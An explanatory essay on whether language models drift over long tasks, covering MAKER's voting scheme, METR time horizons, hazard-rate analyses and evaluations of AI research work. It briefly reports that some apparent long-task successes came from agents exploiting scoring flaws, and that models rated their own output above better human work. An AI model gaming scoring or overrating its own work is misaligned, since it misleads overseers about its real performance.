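Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, segmented a task into the smallest possible steps. Their system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The disks start in a stack on one of three pegs, and the player has to move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves, so 20 disks take at least 1,048,575. In an earlier study they cite, leading reasoning models usually succeeded with up to five or six disks, then failed almost completely as the number of disks increased.

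MAKER makes a separate call to the model for each move. The prompt contains the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, but not the rest of the history. The model replies with the next move and the resulting position, which go into the next prompt.

The strategy moves the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the last move did not involve that disk. Otherwise, it makes the only legal move that involves another disk. With two disks, the small one goes to the middle peg, the large one goes to the third peg, and then the small one goes on top of the large one.

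Several replies compete at every step, and the program keeps asking until one answer has k more votes than any other. To see how reliable this is, suppose that each reply is right with probability p and that all wrong replies agree with one another, which is the worst case. If the right answer wins after w wrong votes, it must have w + k votes of its own. A particular sequence of such votes has probability

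pʷ⁺ᵏ(1 − p)ʷ

If every vote in the sequence switches sides, the wrong answer wins instead, with probability pʷ(1 − p)ʷ⁺ᵏ. The first probability is always [p/(1 − p)]ᵏ times the second. This holds for every possible sequence, so it is also the ratio between the total chances of a right and a wrong result. Since the two chances add up to one,

P(step is right) = 1 / [1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ]

The chance of finishing s steps without an error is this number raised to the power s. The table assumes a single reply is right 99% of the time.

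| Required lead, k | Chance that a step is wrong | Chance of 1,048,575 steps without an error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | Practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | Practically zero |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |
| 5 | 1 in 9.5 billion | 99.99% |

Raising the required lead by one vote makes an error about 99 times rarer, so a task a hundred times longer needs a lead of only one more vote. Errors still accumulate as LeCun's formula describes, but the error rate per step is so low that the accumulation hardly matters. With a required lead of four votes (k = 4), the program needs about four replies per step on average.

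Voting on longer segments would take far more computation. If one reply had to contain 1,000 moves, each with a 99% chance of being right, only about one reply in 23,000 would be entirely correct, so the program would have to generate an enormous number of replies before one answer built up a lead.

In the actual run, Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a fairly small model without reasoning training. Its error rate was around one in 1,000, low enough that a lead of three votes was sufficient to settle each step. They drew the first reply for each step at temperature zero and the rest at 0.1. MAKER made all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

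### Rejecting suspicious replies

MAKER also discards a reply if it is longer than 750 tokens or has the wrong format. The model's error rate rose to about 10% in replies longer than about 700 tokens. In one such reply, the model misread the position, found three legal moves when there should have been only one according to the instructions, and went over the same possibilities until it ran out of space.

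Discarding such replies barely changed the average error rate, because they were rare. It had a larger effect on how often several replies failed on the same step. If errors were independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on only one or two of the million steps, but this happened much more often when the program accepted long replies and tried to repair faulty formatting. A preliminary test had compared two sets of replies to 10,000 random steps and found no step that was wrong in both, but a problem this rare was unlikely to show up in so small a sample.

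The format check catches some wrong answers as well as badly presented ones, because the program rejects any position that does not list each of the 20 disks exactly once. It doesn't check whether the move is legal.

*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) treats MAKER as an example of a general design that divides a task and cross-checks every part. The paper notes that MAKER's votes are repeated random samples, whereas the paper's own theory concerns checks that follow from logic. A vote can therefore make an error very unlikely but can't rule it out.

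### What the designers supplied

MAKER is strong evidence that outside structure can keep a language model accurate over a very long task. It is weaker evidence about whether long chains drift, because MAKER never produces one. The test also leaves out much of what makes long tasks difficult. The designers decided what counts as a step, wrote down a strategy that determines every move, and chose a description of the puzzle that contains everything the next call needs. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short ordinary program could solve the puzzle from the same information, and explain that they wanted to test how reliably a model carries out instructions rather than whether it can devise a plan.

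The method needs a task in which

- a short text can describe the current state completely
- the program can tell when two answers are the same
- the right answer to each step is more common than any wrong one.

A proof of an open problem doesn't fit, because nobody knows the right next step and a promising idea may turn out to be useless much later. A novel doesn't fit either, because any earlier sentence may matter and two good continuations will rarely match. Some of the work in a large software project can be split into independent pieces, but choosing the pieces is often the hard part.

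Meyerson and colleagues began to address tasks that don't come already divided into parts. In a second system, GPT-4.1 mini proposed ways to split a multiplication problem in two, voted on the proposals, and did the same with each half. With enough votes, it solved every test problem with two five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with two six-digit numbers. This is encouraging, but multiplication has well-known methods for splitting a problem into parts, and most long tasks do not. Meyerson and colleagues leave open whether some important problems can't be divided this way, or whether it would take too much computation to find a way to divide them.

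### What dividing a task costs

Every handover between segments can lose information. As an invented example, suppose a task has 1,000 steps, and the risk of an error grows as the text gets longer, from 0.001% on the first step after a reset to 1% on the thousandth. Suppose also that each reset has a 1% chance of losing something essential. Resetting more often would then reduce the errors that come from long text but increase the chance of losing something essential during the task.

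| Steps between resets | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004% |
| 10 | 35% |
| 50 | 64% |
| 200 | 35% |
| No resets | 0.7% |

Resetting after every step is the worst choice here, yet it worked for MAKER because its handovers leave nothing out and the program votes on the new position together with the move. A model summarising a long discussion or a large piece of software can't reliably predict which details will matter later, and the best segment may be much longer than one step.

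Voting also fails if the replies share a mistake. On step 10,241, MAKER needed 18 votes, far more than on any other step. The prompt listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, but some replies read the third peg's list backwards. They mistook disk 14, at the bottom, for the top disk and moved disk 13 onto it. These replies agreed on the move but didn't all write the resulting position the same way, so the program split their votes among different answers, which made it easier for the right answer to win.

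If a model gets a step right only 40% of the time and its wrong answers all agree, voting until one answer leads by three votes picks the right answer 23% of the time. Raising the required lead to four lowers this to 16%. One such step limits the success rate of the whole task, however reliable the other million steps are. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt between votes or using different models, so that the replies are less likely to share a misreading.

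If a plan is wrong, resets and votes on single steps won't reveal it. The strategy in MAKER's prompt works only for an even number of disks. With 21 disks, the same instructions would move the whole tower to the middle peg, and the voters could agree on every move.

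## How long can current systems stay on course?

MAKER's designers wrote the procedure for its million moves in advance. Most long work doesn't come with such a procedure. A programmer looking for a fault in a large system, for example, has to choose the steps, notice which ones failed, and remember what is left to do. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures how much of this kind of work an AI agent can do. An agent here is a language model plus a program that lets it run commands, read the results and continue.

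### METR's time horizon

For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and timed skilled professionals on most of them. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the professionals' successful times. The researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that had no such attempts. One of the shortest tasks, at three seconds, is to pick out the shell script from four file names. An eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trades run 30 times faster.

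Each agent then tried each task about eight times. The researchers fitted a curve to its results, which can be written as

P(success) = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^β]

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the agent's 50% horizon (the value of t at which it has a 50% chance of success), and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With β = 1 and a horizon of two hours, an agent would succeed on 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

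The horizon measures how hard a task is and is a poor guide to how long the agent works on it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. These people also knew little about the project beforehand, so a two-hour task is closer to two hours of work for a new contractor than for someone who maintains the software.

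The 50% in a 50% horizon is an average across tasks, so a model can succeed consistently on some tasks of that length and fail consistently on others. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded on every run of about a third, failed on every run of another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Most of its failures at this length were therefore repeatable, like those of model A in the earlier example.

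### The figures for 2026

| Model | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | 2 seconds |
| o3 (2025) | 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | about 12 hours |

The last two figures come from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* by Cotra (2026), who works at METR. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days.

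All five models write one token at a time, yet the horizon grew by a factor of about 20,000 between GPT-2 and Opus 4.6. This growth is hard to reconcile with the view that token-by-token generation itself keeps reasoning short. Kwa and colleagues also looked at why runs failed. In 12 of 31 failed runs, an older GPT-4 model repeated an action that hadn't worked. The reasoning model o1 did so in only 2 of 32, but it gave up too early in 16, compared with 8 for GPT-4. Better recovery from mistakes seems to be part of the improvement, although o1's failures came on harder tasks.

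The recent figures are very uncertain. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test contains few long tasks and the model can do most of them. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler calculates that a systematic error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between people, would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time barely changes in any version of the analysis.

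The same proportional increase in human time may not mean the same increase in difficulty either. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

The horizon is also much shorter if the agent has to be reliable. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that METR put the horizon of the best public models in early 2026 at about 12 hours for 50% success but only 1.5 hours for 80%. On tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes illegitimate, so the long horizon may be partly due to agents exploiting flaws in the scoring.

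### Do agents fail at a constant rate?

The gap between the two horizons gives a way to test how failure depends on length. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human task time, just as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in every minute. Success then halves with each additional horizon's worth of work:

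P(success) = (1/2)^(t/h)

An agent with an even chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work. This is LeCun's formula with minutes in place of tokens. Solving it for an 80% chance gives

t₈₀ / h = ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.32

so the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, the horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough, given the noise in the data.

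Later ratios fit less well. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, and the figures for early 2026 differ by a factor of eight. In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, dropped the constant rate in favour of a falling one. The new curve, a Weibull distribution, has an extra parameter k:

P(success) = (1/2)^((t/h)^k)

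The failure rate is constant if k is 1, falls as tasks get longer if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. The fitted values were around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. The table applies both curves to an agent with a 12-hour horizon.

| | Constant rate, k = 1 | Falling rate, k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon | 3.9 hours | 1.8 hours |
| 90% horizon | 1.8 hours | 31 minutes |
| 99% horizon | 10 minutes | 37 seconds |
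| Success on a 48-hour task | 6% | 20% |

If an agent's failure rate falls as a task goes on, the agent will succeed more often on long tasks and less often on short ones than a constant rate would predict. Ord adds that METR's own curve fits the data about as well as the Weibull but gives a 99% horizon (the length of task an agent can complete 99% of the time) that is 20 times longer. Nobody therefore knows how long that horizon is.

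### Why the curve can't show what happens within a task

These curves compare different tasks, which can make the failure rate seem to fall even when it is constant within each task. Suppose an agent has a constant failure rate on each task, with a half-life of one hour on half the tasks and ten hours on the other half. Its overall success rate is 72% at one hour and 56% at two, a relative drop of 22%. Between nine and ten hours, the relative drop is only 7%, because the agent has already failed almost all the harder tasks by then. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

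Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that this problem is general. When METR's fitted β is at most 1, either a constant or a rising failure rate within every task can produce the same curve, if the tasks differ in difficulty in the right way. More data of the same kind would not distinguish between these explanations.

Repeated runs can help, because each task's difficulty is the same on every run. If one run succeeds with probability e^(−λt), two independent runs both succeed with probability e^(−2λt), which is also the chance that one run succeeds on an equally demanding task twice as long. This relation holds for any λ, so it also holds on average across easy and hard tasks, provided that the mix of difficulty doesn't change with length. If the failure rate is constant, the chance that two runs both succeed on one-hour tasks should therefore equal the chance that one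 run succeeds on two-hour tasks.

If the failure rate rises in proportion to time, the chance of succeeding at a task of length t is e^(−ct²), and succeeding at two one-hour tasks is as likely as succeeding at one task of about 1.4 hours. More generally, if the chance of success is e^(−ct^k), the equally likely single task is longer than each of the two by a factor of 2^(1/k). A factor below 2 suggests that the failure rate rises over time, and a factor above 2 suggests that it falls.

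Zhao's median estimates for the leading models correspond to a factor of about 1.3 on METR's older set of tasks and 1.4 on the newer set. To avoid counting runs that shared the same technical problems, Zhao also compared only runs launched at different times. In that comparison, the 95% interval lay below 2 for all five leading models on the older tasks and for three of five on the newer ones. When Zhao analyzed all runs but included only tasks with measured human times, none of the ten leading models had an interval entirely below 2.

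This is evidence against a failure rate that falls during a task, but it is weak evidence of drift. If model A solves each task either every time or never, two successes are exactly as likely as one, so the factor is 1 and k is infinite. By this measure, A's failure rate rises as steeply as possible, even though A may not be drifting. Zhao accepts that the results could mean only that difficulty for AI grows faster than the time humans need.

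Real agents resemble A to some extent. In the METR data, Zhao, Nguyen and Fithian found that all the runs agreed in 83% of the combinations of task and model, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent. This may be the most useful number in the data for the question of randomness, because it means much of the difference between success and failure is fixed before the agent starts.

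### Watching the steps

Zhao concludes that researchers need to observe the same task at several lengths. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, did something similar with artificial tasks and nine older models. In one task, the agent follows a hidden chain, inspecting each point to learn the next. Qwen2.5-72B always succeeded with chains of two and four steps, but only 87% of the time with eight steps and 13% with sixteen. If the failure rate per step had stayed constant, 87% at eight steps would have meant 76% at sixteen, so here the rate clearly rose.

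Across all the long runs, step accuracy fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last. Some of that decline may come from earlier mistakes, since in one task a single wrong edit made every later result wrong. When Mittal shortened the history the models could see, success fell faster with length. Sinha and colleagues found the opposite with their running sum, where the latest total contained everything the model needed.

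*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gathers evidence from more realistic work. When GPT-4 edited software, its edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% after a failed edit. Hard problems probably explain part of this difference, since they cause both the first failure and the next. Another set of tasks was run repeatedly, and comparing runs of the same task by the same model removes the differences between tasks. In that comparison, a tool call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be unusual if the previous one was. This supports the idea that going off course makes further deviation more likely, although an unusual call isn't always a mistake. In the paper's mathematical model, success over long runs depends mainly on how often the agent detects and repairs an error.

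### The Illusion of Thinking

A 2025 dispute also centered on the difficulty of separating length from other causes of failure. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models on increasingly large versions of four puzzles, including the Towers of Hanoi. Their study led Meyerson and colleagues to choose that puzzle for MAKER. Beyond a certain size, accuracy fell to zero. As the puzzles approached that size, the models wrote less reasoning, even though they had room for more. Putting the solution procedure in the prompt barely helped.

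In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so a model's success rate can fall sharply as disks are added even if its accuracy on each move stays the same. A model that gets each move right 99.5% of the time and never recovers from a mistake would solve 86% of puzzles with five disks, 28% with eight and 0.6% with ten.

Alex Lawsen replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the test itself caused some of the failures. The models had to list every move within an output limit, and some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution. In these puzzles, pairs of people must cross a river under rules about who may be left with whom, which is impossible for six or more pairs if the boat holds three people. Lawsen also asked models for a program that would print the moves for 15 disks, and they could write one.

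Both objections are correct, but they don't explain all the failures. If a move takes ten tokens, the solution for ten disks takes about 10,000 tokens, well below the limit of 64,000 that the Apple researchers set, though the solution for thirteen disks would exceed it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could solve a Hanoi puzzle of 31 moves but failed on a river crossing with three pairs, which can be solved in only 11, so the number of steps can't have been the only cause.

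*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, a replication later in 2025, supported both sides. A reasoning model still had trouble with about eight disks in the Tower of Hanoi, even when it could work through the puzzle in stages. When the river crossings were solvable, it succeeded with more than 100 pairs. These limits also change quickly. GPT-5 was computing running sums of more than 2,000 numbers within months of the Apple paper.

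### Two long proofs

The longest successful efforts of 2026 were in mathematics. On 8 September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. According to Live Science, about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. If all of them worked throughout, that comes to about 100 years of computer work. The proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force, and a computer has checked it. (The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen that work.)

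In the same month, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Its account, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, describes how dozens of agents wrote the proof in 11 days under one researcher. The agents could follow a proof known since the 1990s, but they had to spell out every step in a form that a program could verify.

Both efforts divided the work among many agents and relied on a proof checker to reject invalid steps. They show that systems built from autoregressive models can complete very long arguments with no errors in the final text, but not how often one agent would have stayed on course alone. As with repeated sampling, the checker could find the same proof among the attempts of thousands of unreliable agents or of far fewer, more reliable ones.

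However, the checker doesn't account for everything, because it can reject a bad proof but can't propose the right idea or choose which intermediate results to aim for.

### Work that nobody can check automatically

Researchers can learn more about a model's own judgement from tasks with no automatic check. METR added such tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), along with tasks that take people much longer than those in the earlier set. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new tests of AI ability, and that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

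Horizons may also be shorter for everyday research inside AI companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares company data with horizons extrapolated from METR's results. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The comparison tests the extrapolation more than METR's measurements, and the companies' tasks differ from METR's, but the gap is large enough to matter when using a horizon to predict ordinary work.

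The research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Graded by hand against that standard, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

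In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. A model that rates its first draft above better work is unlikely to revise it, however much time it has left. This looks more like bias than an accumulation of errors from random token sampling.
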